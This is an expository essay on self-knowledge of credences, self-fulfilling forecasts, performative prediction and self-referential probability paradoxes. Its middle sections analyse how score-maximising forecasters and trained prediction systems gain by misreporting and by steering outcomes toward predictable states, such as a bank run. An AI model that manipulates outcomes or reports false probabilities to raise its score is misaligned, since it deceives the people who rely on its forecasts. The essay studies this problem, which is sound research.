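An eyewitness is 90% confident that the man she picked out of a line-up is the murderer. When she has been 90% confident in similar judgements, she has been right 70% of the time. Roush describes such a record with a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability y that a proposition is true when the person's credence in it is x. A perfectly calibrated person has y = x for every x, but the witness has y = 0.7 at x = 0.9.

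Roush's rule, called Cal, is

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y,

where PR is an objective probability. The witness's credence is 0.9, and when it is 0.9 the objective probability that she has the right man is 0.7, so she should lower her credence to 0.7. The justification is the Principal Principle from the previous section, extended from chances to other objective probabilities such as long-run reliability. The extension needs some care, because a probability of 0.7 *given* that she is 90% confident is not yet an unconditional probability of 0.7. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush fills the gap with a conditional version of the principle.

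Because PR and P are different functions, the witness can know that her credence is 0.9 and also think it unreliable, which seemed to violate self-respect. The separation also avoids a problem that the statistician Philip Dawid raised in 1982. He showed that a coherent forecaster can't revise her forecasts on the basis of a finite record alone, however strongly it suggests that she is miscalibrated. Roush's witness has explicit credences about her own reliability, so the record can count as evidence.

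The size of the correction depends on how good the record is. If the witness thinks it equally likely that her accuracy at 90% confidence is 70% or 90%, her credence should be 80%. A record can also raise her credence if it shows that she is usually too cautious. Her original judgement still matters, because it determines which point on the curve she looks up. Some rival rules give that judgement less weight. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, Anton correctly, and both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. A rule that matches confidence to reliability alone makes each of them 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning doesn't justify any more confidence.

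Suppose the witness, having moved to 0.7, looks up 0.7 in the same record and finds that she is right 60% of the time when she is 70% confident, and 55% of the time when she is 60% confident. If she corrects herself at every step, she goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, and on towards 0.5. She ends up with almost no opinion, even though she gets judgements like her original one right 70% of the time.

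She is using the wrong entries from her record. The entries at 70% come from cases in which she began 70% confident, perhaps because she saw the man from further away. This time she began at 90% and used the record to reach 70%. Lowering her confidence gave her no new evidence about the murderer and didn't change who he was. She should compare this judgement with others that she corrected from 90% to 70%. If her record is accurate and her habits are stable, she is right in 70% of those, so one correction is enough.

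She has to record her original credences separately from her corrected ones. If she records only her final figures, the 70% page might contain 100 old uncorrected judgements, 60 of them right, and 100 corrected ones, 70 of them right. The page would then show an accuracy of 65%, which is wrong for both groups. She must also know what her original credence was. If she says 90% but her real credence was 80%, she will look up the wrong point on the curve, even if her record is perfect.

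### Choosing without knowing one's own credences

Standard decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from her credences, whether or not she knows what they are. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the theory should make better use of those credences. A state is luminous, in Timothy Williamson's term, if anyone in that state can know that she is in it. Isaacs and Levinstein deny that credences are luminous, because nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

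Isaacs and Levinstein give the example of Jane, whose credence in rain is one half, though she is only 50% sure of that. Someone offers her a bet that she wins $2 on if her credence is not one half and loses $1 on if it is. The bet is worth 50 cents on average by her own credences, so she should take it according to standard theory, and she loses. This resembles the loss that Roush attributed to ignorance. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is worse than an ordinary lost bet, because the same credences that make the bet look favorable also guarantee that she loses it.

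In another version, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks these equally likely. Two tickets are for sale at 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 0.4, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she values the rain ticket at 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 cents and the dry ticket at 20 cents. She buys the rain ticket, which can't pay because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, the values are reversed, so she buys the dry ticket, which can't pay because her credence isn't 0.6. She loses 25 cents in both cases, whether or not it rains.

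Jane's credences satisfy Roush's rule of No Gratuitous Interference, because supposing that her credence is high or low doesn't change how likely she thinks rain is. Following the rule protects her from a bookmaker who fixes the size and direction of every bet in advance and trades at her prices. It doesn't protect her here, because the prices are fixed and she chooses what to buy, so her purchases change with her credence.

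Isaacs and Levinstein propose self-confident decision theory, in which Jane should choose by her credences *conditional on* her actual credences, utilities and available acts. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the theory ignores every possibility in which it is 0.4. The rain ticket, which pays if it rains, is then worth nothing, and the dry ticket, which pays if it stays dry, is worth 40 cents, so she buys only the dry ticket. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the rain ticket. The theory takes her credence as an input whether or not she knows what it is, just as a program can use a number stored in its memory without having any beliefs about it.

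The obvious objection is that such a theory can't guide anyone. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that her credences are exactly what they are, and she might do so expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theory has the same problem, because someone who doesn't know her credence in rain can't tell which bets on rain it recommends. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the nickel bet any easier to understand from the agent's point of view. Their proposal is more convincing as advice to a designer. Someone building a robot that can't be certain of its own credences can still make its choices depend on what those credences actually are. The program that gives rain 0.87 could then remain uncertain about that figure without ever losing a bet on it.

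## Beliefs that change the chance of what they are about

Nora has a job interview tomorrow. She gives a probability of 0.9 to getting the job and 0.3 to not getting it. These credences are incoherent, because they add to more than 1. A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that she could be more accurate however the interview turns out. If we measure her inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between her credences and the truth, it is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 if she gets the job and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 if she doesn't. Taking 0.1 off each credence would make her coherent and reduce these figures to 0.08 and 1.28.

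The argument assumes that the interview goes the same way whatever her credences are. But if a credence of 0.9 makes her just confident enough to get the job, and at 0.8 she would stammer and lose it, becoming coherent would raise her inaccuracy from 0.10 to 1.28.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argues that the usual justifications of Bayesian probability cover only facts that don't depend on whether the agent believes them. He pictures the world as a network in which the agent is one point and arrows run from each fact to the facts it helps determine. Facts that help determine what the agent observes and how she reasons come before her, facts that her reasoning helps determine come after her, and the rest are independent of her.

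This order is logical and need not match the order in time. A digit of pi is independent of Nora's guess about it, since it is the same whether someone calculates it before or after she guesses. So is the result of a coin toss from centuries ago that left no trace on her. In Garrabrant's scheme, Nora knows the facts that come before her, so she needs no probabilities for them, and she can use ordinary Bayesian reasoning about the independent ones. Whether she gets the job comes after her, so the usual justifications for Bayesian reasoning don't cover it. But it also depends on independent facts, such as who else has applied, and Garrabrant still wants her to use Bayesian reasoning about those.

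An agent may not know everything in her past. For example, she can watch a coin land under a hand without seeing which side is up. Garrabrant would split this event into a part she saw and a part that is independent of her. That split is harder to make with a bent coin whose bias she is trying to learn. The bias helped determine the tosses she has watched, so it comes before her, but she doesn't know it. This is a problem for Garrabrant's claim about the past, but not for his point about facts that come after the agent.

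Another objection is that a Bayesian can model the agent by treating her credence as one more fact about the world and working out its effects, and that most future events don't depend on anyone's credence anyway. The Sun will engulf the Earth whatever people believe about the date. Both points are correct, and an influence function is such a model of the agent. But once Nora has worked out f, which gives the probability of success for each credence she might have, she still needs a credence p for which f(p) = p, and the laws of probability don't guarantee that there is exactly one.

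### Stable and unstable forecasts

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the newspaper's forecast has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The influence function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Suppose that each day the paper prints, as its new forecast, the probability that the previous day's forecast produced. If the first forecast is 0.3, the next three are 0.246, 0.195 and 0.155, and later ones keep falling towards 0.1. If the first is 0.7, the next three are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and later ones keep rising towards 0.9.

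The slope of f, written f′(p), is the rate at which the probability changes as the forecast changes. Here it is

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

At 0.1 the last two products are zero and the first is 0.4, so the slope is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A forecast of 0.11 therefore produces a probability of about 0.104, and the distance from 0.1 shrinks by more than half each day. At 0.9 the slope is 0.64, so nearby forecasts also move toward 0.9, but more slowly. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so a forecast of 0.61 produces a probability of about 0.612, which is farther from 0.6.

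The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 therefore attract nearby forecasts, while the one at 0.6 repels them. The paper could print 60% and be exactly right, but if it misjudged its readers even slightly, its daily corrections would move the forecast to 10% or 90%.

A forecast can also overshoot. Suppose a radio station announces a probability p of a jam on the motorway, and so many drivers change their route that the probability becomes f(p) = 1 − p. The only fixed point is 0.5. If the station starts at 0.8 and then announces each resulting probability, it will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. If it instead moves a fifth of the way toward the resulting probability each time, its announcements go from 0.8 to 0.68, 0.608 and 0.565, and approach 0.5.

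Treutlein and Hudson, both co-authors of the bank-run paper, give conditions for both procedures. Repeatedly replacing p with f(p) leads to a fixed point from nearby if the slope of f at that point is between −1 and 1. Moving p toward f(p) in small enough steps works whenever the slope is below 1, even if it is steeply negative. The station's function has a slope of −1, so only the small steps succeed. Neither procedure will bring the newspaper to 0.6.

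If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single event, f(p) can't be below p when p = 0 or above p when p = 1, so f(p) must equal p somewhere as p rises from 0 to 1. The theorem also covers forecasts that divide the probability among any finite number of outcomes.

The fixed point is unique if there is some L below 1 such that changing the forecast by any amount changes the probability by at most L times that amount. Two fixed points would violate this condition, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged. This result is part of a theorem by Stefan Banach. The bank run doesn't meet the condition, since the slope at 0.6 is above 1. The radio station doesn't meet it either but still has a unique fixed point, so the condition isn't necessary for uniqueness.

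Many beliefs about one's own abilities probably meet this condition. Suppose a surgeon's confidence steadies her hands, so that if her credence in success is p, her operation succeeds with probability 0.56 + 0.2p. Even complete confidence raises the probability only to 0.76, because most of her chance of success comes from her training. Her only accurate credence is 0.7. She can find it from any starting credence by repeatedly asking how likely she is to succeed given her current confidence, and adopting the answer as her new credence.

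### What accuracy rewards

A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy can score higher by announcing a probability that is not a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper pays its forecaster by the quadratic rule from the first section. If she announces 0.9 for a run, the probability is 0.9, and her expected score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If she announces 1, the probability is 0.946. She then scores 1 if there is a run and −1 if there isn't, so her expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892.

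She does better by announcing that a run is certain, even though she doesn't believe it. Her forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, which lowers her score, but it also makes a run more likely and therefore easier to predict. She could instead try to make the bank predictably safe with a low forecast. The best low forecast is about 0.03, which produces a run probability of about 0.08 and an expected score of about 0.844. Announcing 1 is still her best option, though it is also the forecast most likely to ruin the bank.

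Whether this is a peculiarity of the example depends on how scoring rules work in general. Let G(p) be the expected score of someone who reports p when the probability really is p. For the quadratic rule this is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at one half and highest at 0 and 1. For smooth rules of this kind, the expected score of reporting p when the probability is q is

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

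If reports have no effect on q, the best report is q. If q is f(p), the forecaster's report changes both arguments. When her best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in her forecast. For the quadratic rule, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error is f′(p)(p − ½). The error is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or the slope f′(p) is zero, which means that small changes in the forecast have almost no effect on the chance. Otherwise she gains by overstating or understating the chance.

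The surgeon's case shows that a unique, stable fixed point doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. If she reports her honest 0.7, her expected score is 0.58. Her best report is about 0.767, which raises her expected score to 0.585 and the probability of success to only 0.713. The gain in score is very small, but a system that only maximises its score would still misreport to get it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some influence function with a single fixed point. They also show that if a smooth influence function is drawn at random from a well-spread distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is an optimal report, so an honest forecast in that range earns the highest score only by coincidence.

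The size of the influence limits the size of the error. Under the quadratic rule, if the slope of f stays between −L and L, the best forecast for a single event is wrong by at most L/2. For the surgeon, L is 0.2, so her report can be at most ten percentage points from the truth, and it is actually about five points away. By the same reasoning, when L is below 1, the report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the fixed point, which is 12.5 points in her case.

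Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors are within these limits. For a single event with a linear influence function, they found that the worst errors reach the limit for every slope up to 0.5. The worst errors are smaller for steeper slopes, because almost any forecast comes close to making itself true and reports must stay between 0 and 1.

They also drew 1,000 influence functions at random for forecasts over five outcomes, and found the optimal report for 948 of them within the time limit. The error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the reported and actual probabilities, averaged 0.10. An error of that size could mean that one outcome's probability is seven percentage points too high and another's is seven points too low. The theoretical limits on the error were higher than the actual error by 0.40 on average. Real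 audiences may not respond linearly, so these averages are weak evidence about any actual forecaster, but they show that the errors need not be negligible.

### A repair that works for two outcomes

The error formula implies that if the ratio G′(p)/G″(p) is tiny at every p, the error is tiny for any influence function whose slope stays within a known limit L. Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this for two outcomes with an exponential rule, G(p) = e^(Kp). The ratio is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With L = 1 and K = 100, the forecast is never more than one percentage point from the true probability.

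The rule makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 100 the same misreport is penalized about 17 million times as much near two thirds as near one half. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on such a scale, and a machine trained under the rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such small errors has stakes that vary exponentially.

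The forecaster still prefers some fixed points to others. Since e^(Kp) rises with p, a newspaper forecaster paid by this rule would choose a figure slightly above 0.9 over one near 0.1. She would be almost perfectly honest, but the bank would probably fail. Swapping the roles of the two outcomes in the rule would make her prefer the low forecast, so whoever writes the rule influences what happens to the bank. A later section discusses choosing among fixed points as a way of acting.

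Even this costly repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any amount of influence L, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when L is small this error grows at least in proportion to it. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will fail, survive or find a buyer. If its forecaster simply maximises her expected score, the newspaper can't ensure that her forecasts are honest, however much it pays her.

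### Training that leads to fixed points

The forecaster has a reason to misreport because she counts the score she can gain by making the outcome more predictable. She would have no such reason if she treated the probability of the outcome as given, even though her forecast had helped to determine it. In machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called the study of such cases performative prediction and distinguished two kinds of solution. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score higher when each forecast's effect on the outcome is counted. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would score higher against the probability that this forecast has produced.

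For a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. As Treutlein and Hudson explain, once f(p) is held constant, the best report is f(p), so p can be best only if p = f(p). In the bank run, announcing 1 is optimal but not stable. It produces a probability of 0.946, and with that probability held fixed, a report of 0.946 would have scored higher. If the forecaster reports 0.946 instead, the probability falls to 0.926, and further corrections bring her report to 0.9.

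Some ordinary training methods hold the outcome constant in this way. Suppose a program announces a probability, sees what happens, and adjusts its next forecast to improve the score it would have earned on that outcome. The adjustment doesn't account for the possibility that a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, so the forecast settles only at a fixed point. The radio station's forecast reached 0.5 through small adjustments of this kind.

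The starting point determines which fixed point the program reaches. A program that starts at 0.3 will drift towards 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 will drift towards 0.9, but neither moves because its score is better there. Treutlein and Hudson think this drift is safer than letting a powerful system choose the future that is easiest to predict. The drift gives no protection if the nearest fixed point is a bank run. Treutlein and Hudson would prefer systems that predict only things they can't influence.

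A slight change in the training method can bring back the incentive to manipulate outcomes. If a program tries forecasts at random, records the average score of each and then picks the one with the highest average, it will learn to announce 1, because the recorded scores include the effect of each forecast on the outcome. The same can happen less visibly if engineers compare several learning methods and keep the one with the highest total score, since a method that manipulates outcomes will tend to score highest. Even if training rewards only honest forecasts, the trained system may pursue some other aim on new questions.

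Another approach compares the program with an imaginary expert who knows what probability each of the program's forecasts has produced, but not the outcome. The program's regret is the amount by which the expert outscores it. The expert forecasts the same events, so the program gains nothing by making them predictable. Treutlein and Hudson show that, if the scores don't vary too much, average regret falls to zero in the long run exactly when the average prediction error does. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar result for prediction markets, where people trade bets on an event. If each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point.

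### Leap, Promotion and the garden of imps

Philosophers face the same choice between optimal and stable credences when they ask what it is rational to believe. According to accuracy-first epistemology, accuracy is the basic good of belief, and rules such as coherence matter because following them promotes accuracy. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves tested this view against cases in which a person's credences affect what they are about. Konek and Levinstein defend the view in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, where they discuss three of her cases.

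In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. His influence function is f(p) = p, so every credence is a fixed point. His expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is zero if he is certain of success or failure and 0.25 if his credence is one half. Greaves has conflicting intuitions about the case, because any credence would match the chance but only a credence of 0 or 1 would match the outcome.

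In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence. If p is her credence that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − p. She is in the same position as the radio station. A credence of one half is the only fixed point and also has the lowest expected error. The two standards agree here because, under the quadratic rule, exaggerating a forecast of one half would not reduce its expected error.

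Imps is the hardest of these cases. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence that any one of them will come out is then 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is no child on the grass, x is 0 and all ten are certain to come out. If she also expects all ten, her squared error is 1 for the child on the grass and 0 for the others, for a total of 1.

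In general her expected total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. If only accuracy matters, it seems that she should deny what she can plainly see. Greaves called this an epistemic bribe, and it is hard to believe that a rational person would accept it. Some measures of accuracy would not favour the bribe with these numbers, but Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure there is a case in which it favours accepting such a bribe.

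### Judging a credence and judging its adoption

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves conflates two things we can evaluate. A state of belief is good if it fits the world, while the act of getting into that state is good if it has good effects. They compare beliefs to the detective's record in Anscombe's example, where a shopper uses a list to decide what to buy and a detective writes down what the shopper buys. If the detective slipped butter into the basket because he had written "butter", his record would be correct, but he would not be a better detective.

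On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state of belief to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. She compares the states by how well they fit the world as it is, with the effects of her actual credences already counted, and ignores what would happen if she switched. This gives the verdicts most people want. Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe. Alice is irrational unless her credence is one half. Bob may have any credence about his leap, because the chance matches whichever credence he has.

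For a single proposition with a known influence function, the credences that pass this test are the function's fixed points. The test is the philosophical counterpart of performative stability, while judging the act of adopting a credence corresponds to performative optimality.

If Emily has taken the bribe, she is certain that there is no child on the grass and that ten are on their way, so by her own credences she is perfectly accurate. To apply the test to her, Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy from the chances that her evidence gives her, even where her credences differ from them. By that standard, the best state is to believe in all eleven children. She can see that this state is more accurate than her own, but also that if she adopted it, the ten would become less likely to come out and it would no longer be accurate. Konek and Levinstein admit that their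 requirement isn't fully general, because someone could construct a case in which Emily gains by being wrong about the chances themselves. They also assume that she knows her own credences, which, as the last section showed, is open to doubt.

They have an independent reason for keeping the evaluation of acts out of epistemology. Building the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, made many people's beliefs more accurate. Someone who cared only about accuracy might have had good reason to build it, but a government that refused to pay for it would not have been epistemically irrational. In their view, adopting a false belief in order to make others true is also a practical matter, even for someone who wants only accuracy.

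An obvious objection is that their theory values beliefs for being accurate, yet sometimes forbids the most accurate beliefs available. They reply by comparing this to a man who wants to give his wife a present she will like. He could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The present might then match her wishes better than if he had tried to find out what she wanted. But nobody would call this a good way of choosing presents, because the present is supposed to fit her wishes, not the other way round.

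### Self-fulfilling pessimism

Marxen rejects this defence in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*. He compares a person's credences to a trader's cars. Suppose a used car and a new one have the same market value today, but the new one will lose some of its value as soon as the trader buys it. The trader values a car for its market value, however it came to have that value, but he would still be foolish to ignore the loss that buying the new one causes. Likewise, Marxen argues, someone trying to acquire accurate credences should consider how accurate each one will be once she has it, even if causing good outcomes is no part of what makes a credence good.

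The two comparisons rest on different ideas of what accuracy is for. If accuracy is something to acquire, like money, then Marxen is right that its source shouldn't matter, and the theory cannot rule out Emily's bribe. If it is a standard that a belief has to meet, as a present has to suit the person who receives it, then changing the facts to fit the belief is cheating. Konek and Levinstein need the second idea, but they introduce their theory in terms of the first, describing rational norms as good means to the end of accuracy. Marxen's criticism works against that description but is weaker against the theory's verdicts, which someone could defend without claiming that rational belief is a means to anything.

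Marxen concludes that epistemic rationality doesn't aim at acquiring accuracy, and supports this with an everyday example. Sony has to take a course in mathematical proofs that requires unpleasant preparation. The course will go smoothly if he prepares and be a nightmare if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes highly pessimistic, and his record shows that he avoids such pessimism half the time. It seems rational for him to assign a probability of 0.5 to doing badly.

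Sony's credence of 0.5 is sure to have a squared error of 0.25. If he became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and do badly, so his expected error would be close to zero. Under a theory that ranks credences by how accurate they would be if he adopted them, 0.5 is therefore irrational and certainty of failure is better. Certainty of success would be just as accurate by the same calculation, and he would also pass.

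Richard Pettigrew, who defends a theory of this kind, has an answer to Imps. He thinks people judge whether a belief is rational by checking whether it fits the evidence. This rule of thumb is much easier to apply than a calculation of expected accuracy and nearly always gives the same result, so it isn't surprising if it misleads us about mind-reading children. His answer depends on such cases being rare, but Sony's predicament would be familiar to many students, patients and job applicants.

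At 0.5, Sony is not highly pessimistic, so if he were sure to stay there until the preparation was due, he would do the work and should then expect to pass. His 0.5 makes sense only if his confidence can still change. His influence function has one fixed point near 0 and another near 1, and the 0.5 is his forecast of which one he will reach. Konek and Levinstein's test would reject 0.5 as a settled opinion about the course, but it can allow 0.5 as a temporary opinion about where he will settle.

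### When no credence is stable

Konek and Levinstein also consider a harsher version of Promotion, in which Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence in promotion is below one half and certain not to otherwise. If her credence is 0.3, she knows that she will be promoted and ought to prefer a credence of 1. If it is 0.8, she knows that she won't be and ought to prefer 0. Her influence function jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so it isn't continuous and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. The function never equals her credence, so there is no fixed point. Michael Caie has used a similar case to argue that a rational person's credences may have to be incoherent, an argument that belongs with the self-referring sentences in the next section.

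Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes. They think the same problem can arise in practical choices. Betsy can press either of two buttons that put money into her bank account, and the buttons can detect her preferences. Whichever one she prefers will pay $50 and the other $100. If she has no preference, one will pay $10 and the other nothing. Whatever attitude she has, she ought to give it up. They attribute this to the way the world is arranged rather than to their theory, since any standard can be impossible to meet in some situation.

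Alice lacks a rational credence only if her chance of promotion jumps, though. Suppose it instead fell steeply but continuously, from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. One half would then be a fixed point, and she could rationally have that credence. It would be hard to reach by trial and error, because the slope there is −50. If she kept moving her credence to the latest chance, it would swing between 0 and 1. To settle at one half, she would have to correct less than 4% of the gap between her credence and the chance at each step.

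## Sentences about their own probability

Let L be the sentence "Nora assigns this sentence a probability below one half". If Nora gives L a probability of 0.3, L is true and she should have given it 1. If she gives it 0.8, or exactly one half, L is false and she should have given it 0. Her influence function is 1 for every credence below one half and 0 for every other, so it never equals her credence. If "at least one half" replaces "below one half", both 0 and 1 are fixed points, and which one is correct depends only on Nora's own credence.

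Alice was in the same position with the harsher boss, who would promote her only if her credence was below one half, but a boss who responded less abruptly to her credence would have left her a stable one. L can't be softened in that way, because its truth depends on Nora's credence through its meaning rather than through anyone's behaviour. It is related to the ancient liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Avoiding the word "this" would not eliminate such sentences, because they exist in any language that can express arithmetic and the probabilities of its own sentences.

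### How arithmetic produces self-reference

We can give every sentence of a formal language a number, its code, as a computer does when it stores text. Statements about sentences then become statements about numbers. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) write Pr(x) = y to mean that the sentence with code x has subjective probability y. Pr is a predicate here, so it applies to the codes of sentences as "is even" applies to numbers.

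The diagonal lemma is a result in logic that goes back to Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable sentences. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence G for which the theory proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the code of G and ↔ means "if and only if". To build G, we need formulas with a blank in them, such as "… is even". Take the formula whose code is n and fill its blank with the number n. This is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can describe it. Let d(n) be the code of the resulting sentence. Now consider the formula "d(…) has F". It has a code of its own, say a, and filling its blank with a gives the sentence "d(a) has F". By definition, d(a) is the code of whatever results from filling formula a with the number a, which is the sentence we have just written down. So the sentence is true exactly when its own code has F. If F is the property of having a probability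 below one half, the sentence is L, and we have built it without the word "this".

Most work in formal epistemology avoids the problem by treating probability as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does. From "it will rain" we can then form "the probability that it will rain is 0.7". The longer sentence contains the one it is about, so no sentence built like this can be about itself. However, an operator can attach only to an actual sentence, not to a variable or a description, so we can't express "Nora is certain of something false" or "the first sentence on page 12 is probably true".

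The protection is also incomplete. An operator can express the rule that Alice's boss follows, and once Alice is certain of that rule, she has the same trouble with her promotion as Nora has with L.

### When certainty has to be certain of itself

Cieśliński and colleagues use the predicate and ask how much self-knowledge they can require of a rational reasoner. Their basic system, RKf, applies the usual laws of probability to all sentences, including those about probabilities. For example, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so the system describes an ideal reasoner who knows every digit of pi. A further rule, Necessitation, lets anyone who has proved a sentence in the system add that it has probability 1.

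They leave out Factivity, the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Necessitation and Factivity together lead to a contradiction, as David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 for related notions. Factivity is easy to give up here, since people can be certain of false things.

Suppose we add to RKf the principle that a reasoner who is certain of something is also certain that she is certain of it:

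Pr(φ) = 1 → Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1.

This requires less than full knowledge of one's credences, because it concerns only credences of 1, but it still makes the system inconsistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to Pr(λ) ≠ 1, so λ is true exactly when the reasoner isn't certain of it. The proof follows, with ¬ for "not".

1. Pr(λ) = 1 → ¬λ. This is half of the equivalence, turned round.
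2. Pr(Pr(λ) = 1 → ¬λ) = 1. We have proved line 1, so Necessitation gives it probability 1.
3. Pr(Pr(λ) = 1) = 1 → Pr(¬λ) = 1. If an "if … then" sentence is certain, its second part is at least as probable as its first.
4. Pr(λ) = 1 → Pr(Pr(λ) = 1) = 1. This is the new principle, applied to λ.
5. Pr(λ) = 1 → Pr(¬λ) = 1. This follows from lines 4 and 3.
6. Pr(λ) ≠ 1. Otherwise λ and its negation would both have probability 1, and their probabilities would add up to 2.
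7. λ. It is equivalent to line 6.
8. Pr(λ) = 1. We have proved λ, so Necessitation gives it probability 1, which contradicts line 6.

The last line requires the new principle to be an axiom, something the reasoner is herself certain of, and not merely true. This is because necessitation covers only what the system proves, and the proof of λ used the principle at line 4. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof therefore leaves room for a reasoner who, whenever she is certain of something, is in fact also certain that she is certain of it. λ would be true, and she would be less than certain of it. But she can't treat this self-knowledge as a law of rationality and be certain of the law.

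### Which rules of self-knowledge survive

Similar proofs show that RKf can't include the principle that someone who is less than certain of something is certain that she is less than certain of it, or the converse. It can include the principle that if she is certain that she is certain of something, then she is certain of it, although the converse of this one fails. The principle makes her certainties about her own certainties reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that she has any.

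Self-respect, the rule that P(q | P(q) = n) = n, fails too. If she gives positive probability to being certain of λ, then self-respect requires λ to have probability 1 conditional on her being certain of it. But λ is false if she is certain of it, so that conditional probability should be 0. She must therefore give probability 0 to being certain of λ. Since she is certain of λ exactly when λ is false, she also gives probability 0 to λ's being false, which makes her certain of λ. By necessitation, she is then certain that she is certain of λ, which contradicts the probability of 0 derived above.

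Van Fraassen considered self-respect the uncontroversial part of Reflection, his principle about future credences. Cieśliński and colleagues find that Reflection itself has an odd consequence in their system. If someone's credences will stay the same until some later time, she can't be certain that they will, even if she expects no new evidence before then.

We could respond by limiting self-respect to ordinary subjects such as rain. These proofs don't prevent Nora from knowing exactly how confident she is that it will rain. They use specially constructed sentences to rule out a law that covers every sentence. But weakening the law itself doesn't help much, as Schechter shows in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*. He considers only the rule that a rational person gives no credence to "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Someone would break this rule by giving some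 credence to, for example, "it's raining, and it would be irrational to give rain any credence".

Let M be a sentence provably equivalent to "the rational credence in M is 0". Schechter's rule gives credence 0 to the conjunction of M with that claim. Since the two are equivalent, the conjunction is equivalent to M, so the rational credence in M is 0. But M is equivalent to that conclusion, so we have proved M, and nobody should give credence 0 to a sentence she has proved.

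This argument uses neither proof by contradiction nor the law that every sentence is either true or not true, so rejecting one of them, as some philosophers do in response to the liar paradox, does not block it. Schechter lists other responses, including dropping his rule, denying that M has a rational credence, and sorting credences into levels so that none applies to sentences about its own level. One could also accept the contradiction, but he gives a variant of the argument by which it would be rational to be certain of any sentence.

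### Knowing a probability to within any margin

All these failures involve exact claims, such as a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász look for an agent that can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. They start from a theorem Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which implies that an expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. One response is to leave the liar sentence neither true nor false. In the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that this can also leave a great many useful sentences undefined, and that no test within the language can identify them. They propose instead that a language can contain its own probability function.

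Their reflection principle is

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. The first P is the agent's actual probability function, and the P inside the brackets is the symbol for it in the agent's own language. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* traces how the principle deals with sentences like L. Suppose the agent gives L, now about its own probability, a value of 0.4. The principle makes it certain that this value lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and so below one half. It is then certain of L, and the value was 1 after all. If it gives L 0.6, it is certain that the value is above one half, so it should have given L 0.

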